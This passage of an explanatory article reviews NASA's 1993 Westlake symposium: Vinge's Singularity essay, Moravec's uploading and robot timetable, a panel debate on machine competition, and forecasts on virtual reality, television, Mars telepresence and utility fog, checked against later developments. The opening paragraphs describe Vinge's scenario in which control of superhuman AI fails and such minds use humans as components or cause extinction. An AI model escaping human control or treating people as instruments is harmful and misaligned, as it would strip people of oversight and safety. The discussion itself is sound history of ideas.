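If prevention and control both failed, Vinge expected the result to be "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening. He drew an analogy with the different ways people treat animals, and suggested that a superhuman mind might use human-level minds as components. Some would do nothing but process signals. Others might be very like people, but so single-minded that they would have been put in a mental hospital in 1993.

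Vinge contrasted this with Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" of kindness to one's inferiors, which he remembered hearing in the 1960s but could not trace to a source. The ordinary golden rule has an obvious payoff, because neighbours can return a favour. Vinge admitted that the payoff of Good's rule was hard to put into words, since a person could do little more for a superhuman mind than a rabbit can do for a person. Most of his friends did not believe in the rule. He took only a small comfort from the thought that, if people could manage to follow it, their success might be some indication of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Human kindness would be weak evidence about minds with a very different origin.

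### Intelligence amplification

Vinge compared the Singularity to an avalanche that people could not stop but could set off in different ways. One way was intelligence amplification (IA), reaching superhuman ability by joining people to computers and networks. He wanted researchers to see that work on networks and interfaces was as profound as work on AI, though he did not want less money for AI. He thought that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top mark on any written intelligence test in 1993.

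Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be a much easier route to superhuman minds than AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in people. AI researchers would have to work out what a mind is and then build all of it. As a possible precedent for IA, Vinge cited A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that biological life began as an addition to more primitive, crystalline life.

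Most of the projects he proposed were within reach of an ordinary computer science department:

- Chess tournaments could admit teams of a person and a computer, which might do for IA what admitting computers had done for AI.
- Programs could display difficult optimisation problems in a way that lets a person's intuition guide the search.
- Decision-support systems could take guidance from their users as well as give them information.
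- Office networks could turn a group into a "combination organism", in which members contribute their expertise without their egos getting in the way.

Other proposals involved connecting computers to nerves. Vinge thought that a link into the brain carrying only 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke victims. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but engineers would have to understand the fine structure of vision and place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision. Adding such a link while keeping the brain's existing connections would be harder still. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes as they developed.

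Vinge had hoped to show that intelligence amplification (IA) was clearly safer than AI, but he ended up sure only that IA projects should be considered and that they might provide more options. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". He also argued that people evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. The usual argument for preferring IA is the opposite, that an enhanced person would at least start with human values.

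### A mind that keeps growing

Vinge then imagined that everything went well, so that people became their own successors, those who stayed behind were treated kindly, and anyone could live as long as the universe. Even then, he thought, a mind whose capacity never increased could not go on forever, because within a few thousand years it would be repeating itself like a loop of tape. It would have to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have, once it had grown enough, with the person it used to be.

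The tape loop is an intuition about boredom and forgetting. A mind with a very large memory could go far longer than a few thousand years without exactly repeating a state. But the dilemma remains even without the loop, because anyone who keeps learning for a million years will either forget the original person or retain that person as only a small part of their mind.

Strongly superhuman minds would make identity even less definite. Vinge expected them to communicate far faster than speech allows, and to copy, merge and resize parts of themselves to suit the problem. Human ideas of good and evil apply to separate, fairly stable minds with limited connections between them. He thought these ideas would not fit the new era, though some ethics would still apply, perhaps including Good's rule. On this view, even the best outcome looks a lot like the worst one, in which minds become components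 of something larger.

### Moravec's "Pigs in Cyberspace"

Moravec took up the same problem on the second day of the symposium, in the text for his workshop, "Pigs in Cyberspace". He described how a person might leave the body in stages. People would first spend most of their time in remote or simulated bodies. Electronics would then connect directly to their nerves, and electronic parts would replace the brain bit by bit as it failed. Moravec called this "downloading" a mind into a machine, though later writers usually say "uploading".

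Moravec estimated that a human brain would take less than 10¹⁵ bits of storage, or about 125 terabytes. An uploaded person would also need a simulated body, because people deprived of all sensation begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He allowed a thousand times as much storage for the body and its surroundings, for a total of about 10¹⁸ bits per person and 10²⁴ for a city of a million. The solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. If every hundred of them stored one bit, it could hold 10³⁰ such cities.

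Moravec's cyberspace has abundant space, but minds, including uploaded people, must trade their work for memory and computing time, and those that produce too little shrink and disappear. By his figures, the simulated body and surroundings take up 99.9% of an uploaded person's storage, and an AI can largely do without them. The person also has to turn all data into something familiar, such as coins for accounts and animals for other programs. Moravec compared such a person to someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

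To keep up, people would first replace the simulated body with a simpler program that felt much the same. They would then buy better programs from the AIs for their innermost mental processes. Each purchase would make sense on its own, but together they would produce a mind that was no longer human. A few people might survive by selling "human-flavored art".

Vinge thinks an uploaded person would have to change because living forever requires growth, even if people were treated well. In Moravec's account, the person changes because of poverty, which would no longer force the change if the other minds set aside a little storage for people. By his estimates, a city of a million people would take up a negligible part of the solar system.

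Moravec ended by arguing that if superhuman minds spent even a tiny part of their effort on recreating the human past, they would replay it many times, so the present moment was "almost certainly" one of the replays. This conclusion depends on such minds taking that much interest in people.

Moravec's audience focused on the competition. According to Marc Millis's notes, which NASA printed after Moravec's text, Moravec expected machines to inherit a competitive drive from makers who wanted to dominate a market. Participants questioned whether that drive would survive in minds that were practically immortal. Some suggested that a vast collective mind might get bogged down like a bureaucracy, or that machines might become addicted to artificial pleasure and ignore everything else. They also discussed whether murder would be the same if the victim had a back-up copy.

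### The panel's disagreement about competition

The four keynote speakers argued over the same assumption in their panel discussion. Geoffrey Landis, the moderator, asked what purpose machines smarter than people would have. "Competing against each other," said Moravec. Vinge pointed out that Moravec had not said "competing against us", and Moravec agreed that people would no longer be competing. He expected companies to automate every job, from factory worker to company president. The companies would pay taxes to support people in retirement, and would later move most of their business into space.

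Myron Krueger asked why the machines would have to compete. Computers have no reproductive drive, and he thought corporations were already so interlocked that pure competition hardly existed. Moravec conceded that in a closed market, restraint of trade may be best for all the players, but he said that once a frontier opens up, the company that spreads fastest becomes dominant. Selection among companies needs only some variation, which random numbers could provide. Krueger still suspected that machines would cooperate, and would stagnate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge answered that the first successful robots would probably have makers with a motive to program them that way. He added that competition need not look like the struggle between animals, since bacteria share successful adaptations by exchanging genes.

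Moravec had the stronger argument about drives, because a company can outgrow its rivals whether or not its machines want anything. But nobody on the panel pointed out that his reasoning also undermines the comfortable retirement he promised. If the fastest-growing companies win, those that avoid the taxes that pay for everyone's upkeep will beat those that don't.

Landis wanted to know how to get "from where we are to where we want to be", but Carol Stoker asked whether they wanted a world in which machines put people out of business. Krueger replied that people would invent new tasks for themselves. He then came close to Vinge's argument about prevention when he spoke of "a competition to get to this place you don't want to go". Stoker said they were heading for a collision. Krueger pointed out that people had already accepted, without much distress, that oxen were stronger and calculators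 better at arithmetic.

Moravec thought that robots might let people live as hunter-gatherers had, in small groups with plenty of leisure. Stoker doubted that hunter-gatherers had much free time, and asked what would happen when people had an infinite amount of it and the machines were better at everything. Moravec said the machines would "just become part of the landscape", like all other technology. Landis finally asked what technology each of them would most like to have immediately. Vinge wanted cheap transport to orbit. Krueger wanted to speed up time so that he could see more of what was coming.

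## Forecasts of robots, virtual reality, television and space

Hans Moravec presented a timetable for robots at Westlake, and other participants made forecasts about virtual reality, television and space travel. Most of these forecasts concern particular devices, so they are easier to check than Vinge's forecast of the Singularity.

### Moravec's estimate of the brain

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford connected their computers to cameras and robot arms. Programs that only reasoned were already about as good as college freshmen, but the best programs for controlling robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table. Moravec concluded in "The Universal Robot", his paper in NASA's proceedings, that reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine sight and movement, whereas abstract thought is perhaps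 less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. Later writers named this idea Moravec's paradox.

Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic and a million times less capable at perception, movement and common sense. He considered the two about equal in narrow kinds of reasoning, such as chess.

Moravec based his estimate of the whole brain's computing power on the retina, the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system. Its four layers of nerve cells detect edges and motion, as robot vision programs do. He estimated that a computer would need to do a billion (10⁹) calculations a second to match the retina, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer. He multiplied this by 10,000 to get ten trillion (10¹³) for the brain. He didn't explain the multiplier in the paper, and using it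 assumes that the rest of the brain computes in much the same way as the retina. In 1998 he raised the estimate to 10¹⁴.

Moravec also gave two different rates for the growth of computing power. In his abstract he forecast a thousandfold increase "in the next decade", but in the main text he wrote that machines had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. The abstract was at least two years old by then, since it had appeared in *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), in the programme of the Ars Electronica festival in Austria.

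By his figures, a robot's computer did about a million calculations a second, while matching the retina would take a billion and matching the brain ten trillion. Counting from 1991, computers would match the retina in 2011 and the brain in about 2038 at the slower rate, or in 2001 and 2014 at the faster rate.

The faster rate proved more accurate. Desktop processors reached a billion cycles a second in 2000, and in 2017 Nvidia sold a video-game graphics card that could do about eleven trillion arithmetic operations a second. By Moravec's original figure, hardware parity therefore arrived some twenty years earlier than his slower rate implied, but the predicted robots did not arrive with it.

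### The timetable for robots

Moravec wanted to build minds in roughly the order in which animals evolved them. He expected the "universal robot", a mass-produced machine that people could program for many physical tasks, to pass through these stages:

| Years | What the robot can do | Moravec's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Move about, find objects and handle them by following a fixed program | Reptile |
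| 2010–2020 | Change its behaviour after success or failure | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Practise a task in simulation before doing it | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about the world in its simulation | Human |
| From 2050 | Replace people in every essential task | Beyond human |

He explained the stages with a robot making beef Stroganoff in a cramped kitchen. If a first-generation robot bangs its elbow while chopping the beef, it will keep doing so until the owner moves the robot or the manufacturer changes the program. A second-generation robot has several ways to do each step, each with a numerical weight. After a collision, a "pain" program lowers the weights of the robot's latest choices, and a "pleasure" program raises them when things go well, so the robot gradually learns to chop with its other hand. A third-generation robot has these collisions in simulation before it starts cooking.

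Moravec's first generation of universal robots did not arrive on time. He thought they would start in factories and eventually become cheap enough for some homes, where they might cook gourmet meals and clean bathrooms. The best-known household robot of that decade, the Roomba of 2002, vacuumed floors and had no arms. The PR2, which Willow Garage began selling in 2010, was much closer to his design, with wheels, two arms and several kinds of sensor. But it cost about $400,000, and one that Berkeley researchers programmed to fold towels took about 25 minutes per towel.

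The methods Moravec described for the next two generations appeared closer to the dates he gave. In 2016 Google researchers reported that a group of up to 14 robot arms had become better at grasping objects over about 800,000 attempts. In 2019, slightly ahead of Moravec's schedule, OpenAI trained the software for a robot hand entirely in simulation, and the real hand then solved a Rubik's cube, though it often dropped the cube. However, OpenAI's engineers built the simulation, while Moravec's robot was supposed to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and build its own.

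Moravec misjudged the technology that would make this possible. He listed neural networks and massive parallelism among the fads of the 1980s, which had produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He thought the first universal robots would "almost certainly" run on quite conventional computers, perhaps with ten processors and some specialised hardware. Google's arms and OpenAI's hand used neural networks, which researchers train on massively parallel chips.

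### Reasoning before dexterity

Moravec's timetable puts reasoning last, but by 2026 AI systems were doing a growing share of AI research while robots still struggled with housework. In October 2025 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores Neo could not do on its own, a 1X employee wearing a headset could operate it remotely.

This is a smaller failure for Moravec than it looks from the dates, because he expected the AI industry to keep improving its reasoning programs while roboticists worked on sight and movement, and the two to join forces in the 2030s. His paradox also implies that reasoning should be easier to automate than sight and movement.

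Moravec's main mistake was about how machines would acquire common sense. He complained that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He knew of one attempt to fix this by hand, the Cyc project in Texas, whose builders expected to need more than a hundred million logical sentences about everyday things. He expected faster progress from robots that had to see and move in the physical world. Instead, language models acquired a great deal of common sense from text, without a body.

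Physical skills have also developed unevenly. Driverless cars have to perceive a complicated world and move through it safely, and in April 2025 Waymo's were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Household robots have to pick objects up, which has proved much harder than avoiding them.

Other roboticists were even more optimistic than Moravec. *How Telerobotics Could Help Humanity Explore Space*, an article about a symposium at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in May 2012, quotes an engineer named Wilcox, who thought robots would probably progress through "all of vertebrate evolution, up to and including humans" within 10 to 15 years. That would complete most of Moravec's timetable by 2027.

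### Krueger's ordinary-looking glasses

Myron Krueger had worked since 1969 on a form of virtual reality that required no special clothing. Cameras filmed the user, whose image appeared on a large screen. The user could point at objects there, draw with a finger, or steer through a graphic world by shifting weight from one foot to the other. According to his paper in NASA's proceedings, this had worked for ten years, although it was most reliable when the user stood against a backlit background.

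Krueger thought people would resist goggles and gloves until they cost nothing and did not get in the way. He expected cameras and speech recognition to take over, and wrote, "Point-and-talk will be the standard interface." He thought people would accept only one wearable display, a wireless one that looked exactly like ordinary glasses. It would place graphics and distant colleagues in the room, and cameras the size of a grain of sand would track the wearer's hands. He gave no date, but argued that people who already wore glasses would have no reason to refuse.

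Krueger was right about gloves. Apple's Vision Pro headset, which went on sale in 2024, uses cameras instead of gloves to follow the wearer's eyes and fingers. Krueger had also asked how a computer could show the face of somebody wearing a mask. Apple scans the face beforehand and animates the copy. But the headset weighs more than 600 grams and cost $3,499 at launch, so it has both faults he thought would put people off.

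Smart glasses have done better. EssilorLuxottica, which makes them with Meta, sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Most had a camera, speakers and a voice assistant but no display. In September 2025 Meta added a small display, in the right lens only, and supplied a wristband to control it. The glasses are still far from making colleagues seem to be standing in the room.

Two earlier products show what Krueger's argument left out. Microsoft's Kinect, a camera that let people play video games by moving their bodies, sold eight million units in its first sixty days in 2010. Players didn't have to wear anything, but they still lost interest, and Microsoft stopped making it in 2017. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, went to its first buyers in 2013 and annoyed people who did not want a stranger's camera pointed at them. Krueger had considered only whether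 the wearer would object. The standard interface for most people is still a touchscreen.

### Television and the "ultimate" display

Jay Horowitz of NASA Lewis showed slides on the merging of computers and video. He correctly predicted that analogue television broadcasting in the United States would end in 2009. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting, required full-power stations to end their analogue signals by 12 June of that year.

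The match was partly luck, because Horowitz's date was the last step in a timetable for high-definition television whose earlier steps came late. He expected the FCC to choose a broadcast standard in August 1993 and the first receivers to go on sale in 1995. The FCC adopted a standard in December 1996, and receivers went on sale in 1998. Congress first aimed to end analogue broadcasting in 2006 and later changed the date to 2009.

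Horowitz also calculated how much data an "ultimate" display would need to satisfy human eyes completely. It would fill about 15,000 square degrees of the viewer's sight, against 1,200 for a typical cinema screen. Its brightest point would be 100,000 times as bright as its darkest, which takes 17 bits per colour, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The sum is:

36,000 × 28,000 pixels × 3 colours × 17 bits × 60 images a second × 2 eyes ≈ 6.17 × 10¹² bits a second

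Dividing by eight gives 771 gigabytes a second. Horowitz's sum uses a billion pixels, but he gave the eye's resolution as 0.01 degrees and allowed two pixels for each step of that size, which would take only about 600 million pixels across that field of view. The total would then be about 460 gigabytes a second.

The Vision Pro has 23 million pixels across both eyes, about 1% of Horowitz's figure. But a headset does not have to deliver his full data rate. Geoffrey Landis pointed out in the panel discussion that the retina discards about 98% of the information that reaches it. People also see sharply only at the centre of their vision, so the Vision Pro tracks the wearer's gaze and draws full detail only there.

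Horowitz's list of future displays included a wireless wrist display, which people now have, and a flat wall screen for the home. He thought the home screen would typically measure six metres diagonally, too large for most living-room walls.

### Telepresence in Antarctica and on Mars

Carol Stoker had tested her idea before she came to Westlake. In October and November 1992, her team used a remotely controlled submersible to explore Lake Hoare in Antarctica, which lies beneath three metres of permanent ice. Mars may once have had similar lakes. The operator wore a display over the eyes, and the submersible's camera turned with the operator's head.

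The submersible's cable let it travel about 330 metres from its hole in the ice. Divers could go only about 30 metres, so the submersible could reach roughly 120 times as much of the lake from one hole. An operator typically explored for six hours at a time, while a dive lasted less than an hour. But the submersible had no arm, so divers still had to collect the samples. Stoker thought the displays needed considerable improvement before scientists could work with them satisfactorily.

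The team then moved to McMurdo Sound, and an operator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California controlled the camera by satellite with a one-second delay. Someone on the ice still drove the submersible, so this tested remote viewing more than remote work.

For Mars, Stoker proposed that a rover drive itself to a promising site, with occasional supervision from Earth, and then survey the area. Astronauts at a base on Mars would then do the detailed geology by telepresence, which would let them work anywhere on the planet without travelling. Operators on Earth could not do this well because of the signal delay. Stoker put the round trip for a signal at up to 20 minutes, but this is closer to the longest one-way time, and a round trip can take about 45 minutes.

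Only the robots' part of her division of labour has come about. Teams on Earth send a rover instructions for a day or more of work, and the newer rovers find their own way around obstacles. In December 2025 NASA's Perseverance rover made two drives, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes that Anthropic's Claude had planned from orbital images. Engineers checked the commands on a simulated rover before sending them.

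Nobody has gone to Mars to carry out the rest of the forecast, but in 2013 an astronaut on the International Space Station tested control from orbit by driving a NASA rover at Ames. According to *How Telerobotics Could Help Humanity Explore Space*, a participant at the Goddard symposium named Lester thought a key issue was whether the public and Congress would accept exploration in which people stop short of the site.

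### Utility Fog

In NASA's volume, J. Storrs Hall of Rutgers University proposed filling the air of a room with robots 100 microns across, about the width of a human hair. Each "foglet" would grip its neighbours with twelve telescoping arms to form a lattice. By pushing and pulling together, the foglets could support a person like a chair, or carry an object across the room. In the parts of the room meant to seem empty, they would calculate how air would move and move the same way, so that people could walk through them and breathe.

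Hall chose aluminium oxide for the foglets' shells because a room full of diamond ones might explode like a mixture of fuel and air. He also listed things the fog could not do, such as imitate food or a steel drill bit. The fog would look thick, so people inside it would need special goggles to see.

The proposal depends on a technology that can build machines atom by atom. Hall assumed similarly tiny motors and computers that would take up one cubic micron for every billion instructions they ran per second. Weight and heat would still be problems. He gave the fog's density as a fifth of water's, so the fog in a room of 50 cubic metres would weigh ten tonnes. The room would hold 50 trillion foglets. He estimated that their computers would give off a few kilowatts of heat per cubic metre if they all worked at once, or more than 100 kilowatts for the room. He planned to leave most of them on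 standby.

Nobody has built a foglet, but engineers have built machines with some of its features. In 2014 a Harvard team programmed 1,024 small robots, each about three centimetres wide, to arrange themselves into flat shapes. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described swimming robots about 200 by 300 microns in size, each with its own computer and sensors. These are close to the size Hall proposed, but they work in liquid and have no arms.

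### Other contributed papers

Alan Holt of NASA headquarters described a reusable ship that could carry at least eight people to Mars and the outer planets. He thought a well-supported programme could assemble and test it at a space station by 2010. The ship would have four fusion reactors and thirteen main parts, each launched separately on a Space Shuttle or a Titan IV rocket. It would also increase its thrust by screening or distorting gravity, which no known physics allows. The International Space Station has had a permanent crew since 2000, but nobody has built such a ship there. The last Titan IV flew in 2005 and the last Shuttle in 2011.

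Landis's paper dealt with the Fermi paradox. If even a few civilisations colonised other stars, they should have filled the galaxy in a few million years, yet there is no sign of them. Most explanations have to assume that all civilisations behave the same way, for instance that they all destroy themselves or prefer to stay at home. Landis needed only three assumptions: that colonists can reach only nearby stars, that they cannot take over a settled one, and that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony then has some probability P of sending out colonists in turn.

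This makes colonisation a percolation problem, like water seeping through porous rock. Expansion always dies out if P is below a critical value. Above that value, colonies spread without limit but leave empty pockets, surrounded by civilisations that do not colonise. The critical value is about 0.311 for a cubic grid in which each star has six neighbours. Landis's simulation with P at one third, just above this value, left large, irregular voids, and Earth could be in such a void.

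For the real galaxy, Landis guessed five suitable neighbours and a P of one third. Even if all five were settled, there would be a 13% chance, (2/3)⁵, that none would send colonists to the star in the middle. He admitted that nobody can estimate P reliably. He also ignored the drift of the stars, which changes their neighbours over about a million years, arguing that a civilisation that had stayed at home that long would probably never leave. However, drift could still bring an empty pocket within reach of expanding civilisations.

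Debra Vrabel of Sverdrup Technology made the most accurate broad forecast among the contributed papers. She expected computing and communications to merge into a global system that would give people most of the information they needed at any time and in any place, and would transform almost every profession, including journalism. The web and the smartphone have very nearly done this. She based her forecast on products already on the market, but the most important one, the World Wide Web, was only just becoming available. On 30 April 1993, a month after the symposium, the European physics laboratory CERN made the web's software free for anyone to use.
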